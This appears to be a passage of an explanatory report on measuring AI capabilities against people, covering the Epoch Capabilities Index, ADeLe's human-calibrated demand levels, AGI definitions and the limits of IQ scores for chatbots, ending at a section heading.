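An item response model can place people and AI models on the same scale by treating both as test takers, which METR's time horizon cannot do. The best-known such scale for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It works well for comparing AI models, but Epoch fits it only to them, so it has no values for people. One published attempt to add people produced values that depend heavily on which tests those people had taken.

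### Ability, difficulty and slope

The Rasch model gives each question one number, its difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a slope:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The slope sets how fast that chance changes as ability rises above or falls below the difficulty.

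| Ability of the test taker | Chance on a question with slope 1 | Chance on a question with slope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 95% | 99.99% |

The steeper question separates abilities of 0 and 2 much better than the other question does, but it barely separates 2 from 4. This is the same problem that perfect scores cause, and the remedy is to add harder questions.

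Solving the formula for ability shows where a given score puts a test taker:

ability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope.

A score of 90% corresponds to an ability 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 1, but only 0.55 units above it if the slope is 4.

### How the index links old and new models

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to whole benchmarks, replacing the question with a benchmark and the probability with a model's percentage score. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with three or fewer scores. They then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

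Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. If both slopes were 1, the two difficulties would be about 2.7 units apart. An old model that scores 30% on the first set and zero on the second can then go on the same scale as a new model that solves all of the first set and most of the second. Neither benchmark alone could measure the distance between these two models.

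Like an Elo list, the fit needs an anchor, so Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
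| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by convention |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

The last value comes from Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without this kind of reasoning have gained 6 points a year.

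Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting a model's index value by comparing it with those of familiar models, because the value alone doesn't describe what the model can do. For example, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini is about halfway between them. Ho and colleagues also found that ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, but neither comparison shows where a person would be on the scale.

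### Adding people to the fit

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to the scale by treating each group of them as if it were a single AI model. The lab collected human scores from earlier studies and refitted the whole statistical model with these groups included.

| Group | Estimated ability | Human scores in the fit |
|---|---|---|
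| Average human | 0.55 | 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 40% on MATH level 5, 72.4% on OSWorld, 96.8% on GSM8K |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, 79.6% on PRBench Finance |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on GeoBench, 90% on MATH level 5 |

GPT-5 has an ability of 2.81 in this fit, above the domain experts and below the committees. The order of the groups is plausible, but the values are based on very few scores. Two groups of PhD-level experts who took GPQA Diamond scored 11.5 percentage points apart. With a slope of 1, that difference corresponds to 0.63 units, more than the 0.55 units that Ho and colleagues estimate the leading AI models gained in a typical year. MMLU's creators estimated the domain experts' score on that test.

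The top performer group matters most for measuring a superhuman lead, and it consists of two people. One is a top player at GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken, and the other is a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither has a score on the other's test, so the group's value of 4.53 describes an imaginary person who is among the best in the world at both. The value also depends on how the model extrapolates from two scores of 90%.

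We can roughly convert these values into ECI points, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 appear on both scales. A straight line through the two models puts the domain expert at about 145 and the top performer at about 184. That would place the top performer 17 points above GPT-6 Astra, or a little over a year of progress at the recent rate. But the two models' scores are close together, so a small error in either one causes a large error in the estimate for the top performer. Moving Gemini's score to the ends of Epoch's interval gives 167 to 197 for the top performer, and at the low end GPT-6 Astra has already caught up. The lab projects that AI will reach the top performer's level in October 2027, with an interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval leaves out the uncertainty about the top performer's score, which is probably larger than the uncertainty it includes.

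With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. To get a sensible order, the lab also had to remove eight benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual puzzles that people find easy and AI models have found hard.

The main reason is that crowd workers mostly took tests that people find easy, while experts mostly took hard science exams. The fit treats a test as harder the more AI models get wrong on it, so it gave the crowd workers a lot of credit for tests that almost anybody could pass. When the lab assumed that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. Better data would therefore fix much of the ranking among people. It wouldn't settle how people compare with AI, because the experts would then be far ahead of many AI models on the puzzles but behind the best ones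 on science questions.

### Puzzles and research mathematics

In the two-parameter formula, a test taker with higher ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, as long as the slopes are positive. So if a person does better than an AI model on one benchmark and clearly worse on another, no single ability value for that person can fit both results.

ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest part of FrontierMath are the clearest example. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, while the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. A scale based on this benchmark alone would have placed people far above every AI model. It couldn't have shown how far, because people had a perfect score and AI models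 were close to zero, and the curve relating ability to score is flat at both ends.

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The best AI score was about 5% when the benchmark appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Probably no individual could match that, because the problems come from many specialities and take specialists a long time. The nearest human result is 35%, from teams of undergraduates and subject experts, about 40 people in total, who had four and a half hours and internet access. That figure counts every problem that at least one team solved, and the FrontierMath problems they were given were easier overall than Tier 4.

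A person is therefore above the best AI models on one benchmark and far below them on the other. A value in between would wrongly predict a middling result on both. The result also depends on whether "people" means one person or all of them. The mathematicians who wrote the Tier 4 problems could together solve the whole set because they know the answers, though each may be able to solve only a few.

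The gap on the games is closing quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. If AI models match and then pass people on such puzzles, a single number will at least put the two in a consistent order, though the size of the gap would still depend on the benchmark.

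In the general item response model that Jo and Wilson describe, each test taker has several abilities instead of one, and each question weights them differently. A person could then have high ability on unfamiliar puzzles and low ability in research mathematics. This fits the results better, but "how far ahead is the AI?" then has several answers, and combining them requires deciding how much each ability counts. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has since fitted a model with four abilities. In it, the leading AI models rank above every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below the human experts on abstract puzzles.

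AI models also differ from each other in ways that a single number doesn't capture. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI calls the single number "over-simplified". Still, it loses fairly little information about AI models, since Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. People's strengths differ from those of AI models much more than the models' strengths differ from each other, so measurement invariance fails more badly for people.

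### Twice as fast

An index without people on it can still show whether AI is improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined this at Anthropic, using the company's own version of the ECI. The main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

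The ratio matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently" do so.

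"Twice as fast" doesn't require a true zero, but it does require equal intervals, so that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024. Epoch says that its scale is linear in this sense. The benchmark scores can't confirm it, because a differently spaced scale fits them equally well. Define c as e^ability and d as e^difficulty, and the formula becomes

expected score = c^slope / (c^slope + d^slope).

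Every prediction stays the same, but adding a fixed amount to ability now multiplies c by a fixed factor. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on the first scale is therefore growth of 73% a year on the second.

The time horizon has doubled with roughly every 5 points on the index. If that pattern held, a company whose models started with a horizon of one hour and improved by 15 points a year would reach a horizon of about eight hours after one year.

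| | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 140 | 1 hour |
| After one year | 155 | 8 hours |
| After two years | 170 | 64 hours |
| Gain in the second year divided by gain in the first | 1 | 8 |

Progress is steady on the index, but the gain in hours is eight times as large in the second year as in the first. Both descriptions are correct. The index treats steps as equal if they multiply the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor, which is reasonable but still a choice.

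The speed-up METR found could likewise come from the scale. If each point above Anthropic's level in October 2025 represented only 53% as much progress as a point below it, the company's models would have improved at a constant rate. Results from other companies make such a large distortion less likely. Their models have passed through the same range, so they should have appeared to speed up too if points there were easier to gain. But Epoch found that the frontier across all companies rose in a straight line from September 2024 until the summer of 2026. This check isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's index may use different benchmarks and Epoch's covers only models that companies have released.

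METR's estimate also depends on choices unrelated to the shape of the scale. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

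The data don't clearly show a change to a steady faster rate, either. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. The two versions are similar for the past year but give different forecasts for the next one, because a jump from one unusually strong model may not happen again.

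METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration seems more likely to be real than an artefact of the scale, but the evidence that the pace has doubled is considerably weaker than the evidence that it has increased.

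## Can a scale built on human performance measure anything above it?

The Epoch Capabilities Index derives each benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores. A human-anchored scale instead defines difficulty by the share of people who can succeed, so a level keeps its meaning when new AI models appear. But if a task is too hard for everybody, that share is zero, whether the task is slightly or vastly too hard. Such a scale can rank tasks up to the limit of the best people, but ranking harder tasks requires some other source of information.

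### Eighteen scales of difficulty

The most developed scale of this kind is ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The 2025 preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues) introduced it, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover other things that make a question harder, namely how unusual it is and its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Volume therefore resembles METR's task length.

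Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. A story that tests whether the reader notices a character's false belief may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. To check its ratings, five team members rated 50 questions on each scale and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs at an average of 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

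To measure an AI model's knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level than natural science. They fit a logistic curve to the model's share of right answers at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which was 4.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

This number is more stable than a test score. The Llama model answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 question would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. The ADeLe Team considers this an advantage over Epoch's index, whose values can shift as models and benchmarks are added.

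The levels are good predictors of which questions a language model will get right. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to make this prediction from a question's levels and a measure of how easy it is to guess. They compared it with a language model they had fine-tuned to predict from the question's text. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a question the tested model answered correctly above one it got wrong. Ranking at random would give 50%.

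| Questions to predict | Using the demand levels | Using the fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 81% | 79% |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 75% | 69% |

Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the project, reports in its summary *ADeLe* that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and the Llama model.

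Zhou and colleagues also found that larger models mainly have more knowledge, while models that reason at length before answering do better at logic and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. Only about 300 questions tested this last ability. In the ADeLe Team's comparison of 14 benchmarks, nine measured none of the abilities they were designed to measure. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the tests require such different levels of reasoning.

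### What a level is supposed to mean

Zhou and colleagues wanted level 4 to mean the same on every scale. They began with knowledge, where the levels correspond roughly to stages of education from elementary to graduate school. They estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer a question at a given level. They applied this rule of thumb to all 18 scales, so success should become ten times rarer with each level.

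They also give a more exact definition. A question is at level 4 if at least 95% of random samples of 10,000 people would include someone who answers it correctly, but fewer than 95% of samples of 1,000 people would. If p is the share of people who can answer, the chance that a sample of 10,000 includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. That chance reaches 95% when p is about one in 3,300, so about that share of people can answer the hardest questions at level 4.

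Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, use a formula that puts nearly the same share in the middle of level 4 instead of at its upper end:

p = B^(0.5 − L),

where L is the level and B, the base, is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each step. With a base of 10, level 4 means one person in about 3,200. The 0.5 puts each whole-number level in the middle of a range, which for level 4 runs from one person in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

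A level describes how difficult a question is, not how whoever answers it ranks among people. If the levels have their intended meaning, one person in 6,300 can answer a typical question at level 4.3. The Llama model answers half of the natural science questions at that level, but this doesn't show that it is as good as the top person in 6,300. If the same few people could answer all these questions, they would be well ahead of the model, but if each question needed a different specialist, nobody would come close to answering half of them, and the model would be ahead of everyone.

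Knowledge is probably closer to the second case, since few people are experts in both beetles and stars. An AI system could therefore overtake the top human on a knowledge scale long before reaching the top of the scale. To find out where that happens, researchers would have to give people the same questions and fit a curve for each person. Zhou and colleagues fitted curves only for language models.

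### Testing the levels on people

Romero and colleagues tried to find out whether each step really makes success ten times rarer. They collected questions with known human success rates, mainly from four sources:

- PISA, an international school assessment of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, which tests younger pupils in mathematics and science
- ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests that people around the world have taken, though many of them are students in the United States
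- UK Biobank, a health study in which 168,415 British adults took a two-minute reasoning test

None of these groups is a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. They gave the models the question, the answer, the group's success rate and a description of the group, and told the models to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and other factors. The success rates for the world population are therefore language models' estimates rather than measurements.

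As a test of the method, the language models estimated a whole sample's success rate from that of a subgroup, such as its younger members or one country's pupils. The whole sample's actual rate was known. The last column of the table shows the error from assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup.

| Test | Average error of the language models | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
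| ICAR | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 |
| TIMSS | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.13 |

An error of 0.03 is three percentage points. On ICAR the language models roughly halved the error, but on TIMSS they were no better than making no adjustment. They also ranked the TIMSS questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted estimates did. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true success rates, compared with 0.83 without adjustment.

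In the TIMSS results, the correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute this gap to cultural distance from the models' training material, and expect better models to reduce the problem. But most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so the method is weakest for much of the population it has to cover.

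Small errors also matter more for hard questions. Suppose one person in 1,000 can answer a question, which puts it at level 3.5. An estimate three percentage points too high, 3.1%, would put it at level 2. The same error on a question that half of people can answer hardly changes its level.

The models' estimates of the world population's success rates also varied widely. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' success rates by an average of 9 percentage points, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. If 60% of pupils answered a question correctly and the models lowered that rate by these amounts, DeepSeek's estimate would be 51% and the others' about 16%. These estimates are half a level apart, and which is closer is unknown because the world population's rate has not been measured.

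Subject to those reservations, Romero and colleagues found that the base varies enormously between scales. The third column uses the formula above with each fitted base. The last column also includes each fitted line's starting point, which the formula leaves out.

| Scale | Base | People who can answer at level 4 | The same, with the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 185,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
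| Attention | 17.2 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Intended for every scale | 10 | 1 in 3,200 | – |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,350 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 21 |

Level 4 is thousands of times rarer for volume than for comprehension, so a model with an ability of 4 on both scales would be exceptional in volume but fairly ordinary in comprehension. Romero and colleagues propose rescaling the levels to correct this. They report that, after rescaling, current AI models stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

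The exact bases are uncertain because each line is fitted to at most five averages, one per level. For understanding other minds, which had the fewest questions, the line slopes the wrong way, which would mean that harder questions were easier for people. The evidence against a common base of 10 is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

Zhou and colleagues also want level 6 in ADeLe to mean twice the demand of level 3, which requires a true zero. On the comprehension scale, the fitted line puts level 0 on the rubric at about level 1 on the population version. The two versions therefore don't share a zero, which casts doubt on this aim.

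### Where the scale runs out

If the base is 10, the formula also gives the number of people, out of the world's roughly 8 billion, who could answer a question at each level.

| Level | Share of people | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 3,200 | 2.5 million |
| 6 | 1 in 320,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 32 million | 250 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.2 billion | 2 or 3 |
| 11 | 1 in 32 billion | probably none |

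The expected number of people who succeed falls to one at level 10.4, or at level 7.1 with a base of 32 and level 14.5 with a base of 5.1. Beyond that point p is zero, which the formula doesn't give at any finite level. Presumably no one can beat Stockfish 18, or a far stronger engine, in a long match without help. A rating list can separate the two engines, but a scale based on human success can only place both tasks above 10.4.

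In practice, we run out of data at a much lower level. About 450,000 students took PISA. If all of them tried the same question and failed, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 150,000 such students can answer it. The question would then be above level 5.7 for students of that age, but we couldn't tell whether it was at level 6 or level 10.

ADeLe's own questions stop at about the same place. Zhou and colleagues had few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models still answered many of those correctly. Estimating such a model's ability, the level at which its curve crosses 50%, then requires extending the curve beyond the data. Suppose a model answers 80% of level 4 questions and 70% of level 5 questions. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 6.6. If the model instead answers 75% of level 5 questions, the curve crosses 50% at level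 8.8.

When fitting the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with a success rate of zero at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. This prevents absurdly high ability estimates, but it also makes estimates above 5 depend partly on the artificial point.

Near the top of the scale, how few people can answer a question is also a poor measure of its difficulty. If only 250 people speak a language, a simple question in that language is at level 8 in the table, though every speaker would find it easy. ADeLe's rubrics avoid this problem by describing what a question demands, but calibrating the rubrics by counting the people who succeed brings it back.

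### Definitions that stop at a human reference

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad range of abilities comparable to a person's, use a human threshold instead of a scale of rarity. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, ranks AI systems against skilled adults. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes it, a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. Above these is a "superhuman" level for systems that outperform everyone.

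What a percentile means depends heavily on the reference group. The 99th percentile of professional Go players is far above the 99th percentile of all adults, most of whom have never played. The top level, "superhuman", also has no upper limit and no divisions. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than AlphaGo Master, but if both are better than every person, they get the same rating. The boundary between "virtuoso" and "superhuman" can also be unclear. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses AlphaGo as its example of a superhuman system, while the other summary lists it as a virtuoso.

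*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a lower standard, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides human cognition into ten components, including mathematics, working memory and speed, and tests each with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. Each component contributes up to 10% of the overall score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

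This works well as a checklist of what a system still lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates such definitions highly for stating exactly whom they compare AI with and for building on a century of test design. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a plain average because high scores on some abilities can hide the complete absence of another. Long-term memory storage and retrieval are two of the ten components, so a system with no long-term memory could still score 80%.

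The cap on each component is the bigger limitation for measuring a superhuman lead. A system that solves research problems no mathematician can solve gets at most 10% for mathematics, the same as one that does mathematics like a well-educated adult. Many people would be at or near the cap in their own field, so the score also can't show how far the best humans are ahead of a well-educated adult.

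Comparing AI systems with large groups of experts instead of one expert helps only a little. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that outperform such groups on virtually all tasks. That is a much harder test, but it is still pass or fail, with no unit for how far a system exceeds the experts.

### Measuring beyond the best people

One way to measure performance above the human level is to define difficulty by a property of the task. When the task is factoring a number into primes, that property could be the number of digits. We can make the number as long as we like, and anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying the factors. We could measure one system at 100 digits and another at 200 without finding a person who can factor numbers that long by hand.

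However, such a scale measures only one skill. Zhou and colleagues considered generating reasoning problems with more and more components, but decided against it because a step on one such scale wouldn't be comparable to a step on another. The number of digits also doesn't measure ability by itself, since going from 100 to 200 may be a much larger advance than going from 50 to 100.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose adding a second rubric that would divide the questions now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, continuing the same pattern. This would keep the scales general, but somebody would have to write convincing examples of level 9 questions that about 25 people in the world could answer. The team's raters already disagreed about some of the hardest questions because they lacked the necessary knowledge.

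Results from AI systems could show whether the new levels are in the right order. If systems of all kinds succeed less often at level 8 than at level 7, level 8 is probably harder. But those results can't show that success at level 8 would be ten times rarer among people than success at level 7. Above the range where people can be tested, the scale would in effect measure difficulty for AI, and its connection to human performance would be extrapolated from the lower levels. Because the fitted bases differ so much, a long extrapolation could be wrong by several levels.

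Head-to-head play has so far worked best for measuring performance above the human level. Chess ratings distinguish one superhuman engine from another without anyone having to judge how hard chess is, despite draws, self-play bias and weak links to human players.

Most work has no winner as a game does, so somebody has to judge which of two results is better. The scale can then measure only differences that the judges can recognize, though people can usually recognize better work than they could produce. A mathematician can often check a proof she would never have found, and a computer can check a formal proof that no person could follow. Business plans and military strategies can't be checked this way, and judges may prefer the plan they find easier to understand.

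## Why do IQ scores break down for AI?

IQ is the best-known scale based on human performance, and news reports often use it to compare chatbots with people. For example, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 an IQ of 136, higher than 99% of people. Like ADeLe's levels, IQ expresses how rare a performance is among people, so it can't measure a large lead over the top human. The highest IQ expected among all living people is about 195. AI systems' scores become hard to interpret far below that level, because the tests rely on patterns in human ability that AI systems may not share.

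### How an IQ score is made

The developer of an IQ test first gives the questions to a norm sample, a group that represents the population the test is for. A later test taker gets a raw score, usually the number of right answers. The developer works out what share of the norm sample had a lower raw score and converts that share into a position on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

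Suppose an IQ test has 35 questions and a norm sample of 2,000 people. Someone answers 28 questions correctly, and 1,820 people in the sample scored lower, which is 91% of them. On a normal curve, 91% of the area lies below 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the person's IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.34, or about 120.

The bell shape comes from this conversion, so harder questions would produce the same curve. The gap in ability between scores of 100 and 115 therefore needn't be as large as the gap between 115 and 130, which makes IQ an ordinal scale.

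An IQ score also depends on when the norm sample took the test. Riot IQ (2026), a company that sells an online IQ test, notes that people's performance on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade. A performance that scores 100 on one set of norms would therefore score about 97 on norms set ten years later.

### Where the population runs out

An IQ can be turned back into a rarity with the same normal curve.

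| IQ | Share of people at or above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 182 million |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 10.8 million |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 1 in 8.3 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

An IQ of 200 would belong to one person in 76 billion. That is over nine times as many people as are alive, so no living person would have one. If 100 billion people have ever lived, the highest IQ among all of them would still be only about 201.

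IQ tests have very little data on high scores. A norm sample of 2,000 people should contain two or three above 145, so any higher score depends on assuming that the normal curve still holds where there is almost nobody to check it against. The web page *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* puts the leading AI models of 2025 at "195 or greater", though it warns that norms based on average people make extreme scores hard to interpret. Nobody could have measured an IQ of 195 directly, because that would take a norm sample of billions.

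In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. Taken literally, this score is 424 standard deviations above the mean, and the odds of a person scoring that high are one in a number with about 39,000 digits. Bostrom argued that we would have no idea what such an AI could do. It might even have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, if it consisted of special-purpose programs for solving test questions.

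### A simple program with a normal IQ

Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe had already written a modest version of such a program, described in *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (2003). Its roughly 960 lines of code recognized common types of question, such as number series, and applied a routine for each. It scored between 59 and 112.5 on twelve IQ tests, averaging 96. That average would put it ahead of about 40% of people, but it could do nothing except answer test questions.

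In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed using IQ tests to judge machine intelligence. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet* (2012), using the program as evidence. They argued that IQ tests leave many abilities unchecked because nearly all people have them. A person who can continue a difficult number series can almost certainly hold a conversation and learn a new game, but a program may not be able to do either. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted tests whose difficulty comes from the mathematics of computation, so that the tests would work for any kind of test taker.

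That program shows that a score in the normal human range is possible with almost none of the abilities that usually accompany it in people. It doesn't show that the scores of today's chatbots are meaningless, because they can do far more than the program could.

### What chatbots score

Most published IQ scores for chatbots come from TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott. It uses both a public test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, and a set of questions that Lott has kept off the internet.

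The public test has 35 visual puzzles in which the test taker completes a pattern. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains that models that can process images get the original pictures, while the others get descriptions in words. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask the same question up to ten times and scores the latest answer. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists the results from April 2026, with some models tested on both the pictures and the descriptions.

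| Model | IQ with descriptions | IQ with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

GPT-5.4 Pro reached a score that one person in 741 achieves when it was given the test questions as pictures, but 96% of people would beat the score it got when it was given descriptions instead. The low score seems more likely to come from a technical fault than a real weakness. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports a similar case, in which GPT-5.5 Pro scored 73 on the public test but 130 on the unpublished questions.

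The 48-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6 probably has a different cause, since most of the models did worse with pictures. A description removes part of the task, because someone who reads that a triangle points up, then right, then down no longer has to notice the rotation in a drawing. The norms come from people who saw the pictures, so strictly they don't apply to the scores in the middle column.

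### Ceilings and practice

Mensa Norway's test gives scores only up to 145. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 Pro both reached that ceiling, which is the perfect-score problem again.

Near the ceiling of an IQ test, a few questions make a large difference to the score. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly and outscored nine people in ten, which corresponds to an IQ of about 120. If an IQ of 145 requires a perfect score, the last ten questions are worth about 2.5 points each. The six-point gap between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the test with pictures would then be a difference of two or three questions.

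A public test may also have been in a model's training data, which is why Lott wrote the unpublished questions. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. A score of 136 would put it in the top 1% of people, and 116 in the top 14%. Training on the public questions would explain the gap, but so would unpublished questions that are harder than their norms account for. Giving both sets to the same group of people would show which explanation is right.

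By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 136 on the unpublished questions, the same score that o3 got on the public ones 15 months earlier. ETtoday reports 130 for Claude Fable 5 and about 117 to 123 for GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude Opus 4.8. Memorizing the public test can't explain this progress, so the models have probably become much better at this kind of puzzle.

Even if the test questions are kept off the internet, a model can practice on similar ones. Pattern puzzles use a limited number of rules, such as rotating a shape or adding one more dot, and a model can learn those rules from published examples. The norms are based on people who have seen few such puzzles, so a person who had studied thousands would also get a score that exaggerated their general ability.

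### Abilities that go together in people

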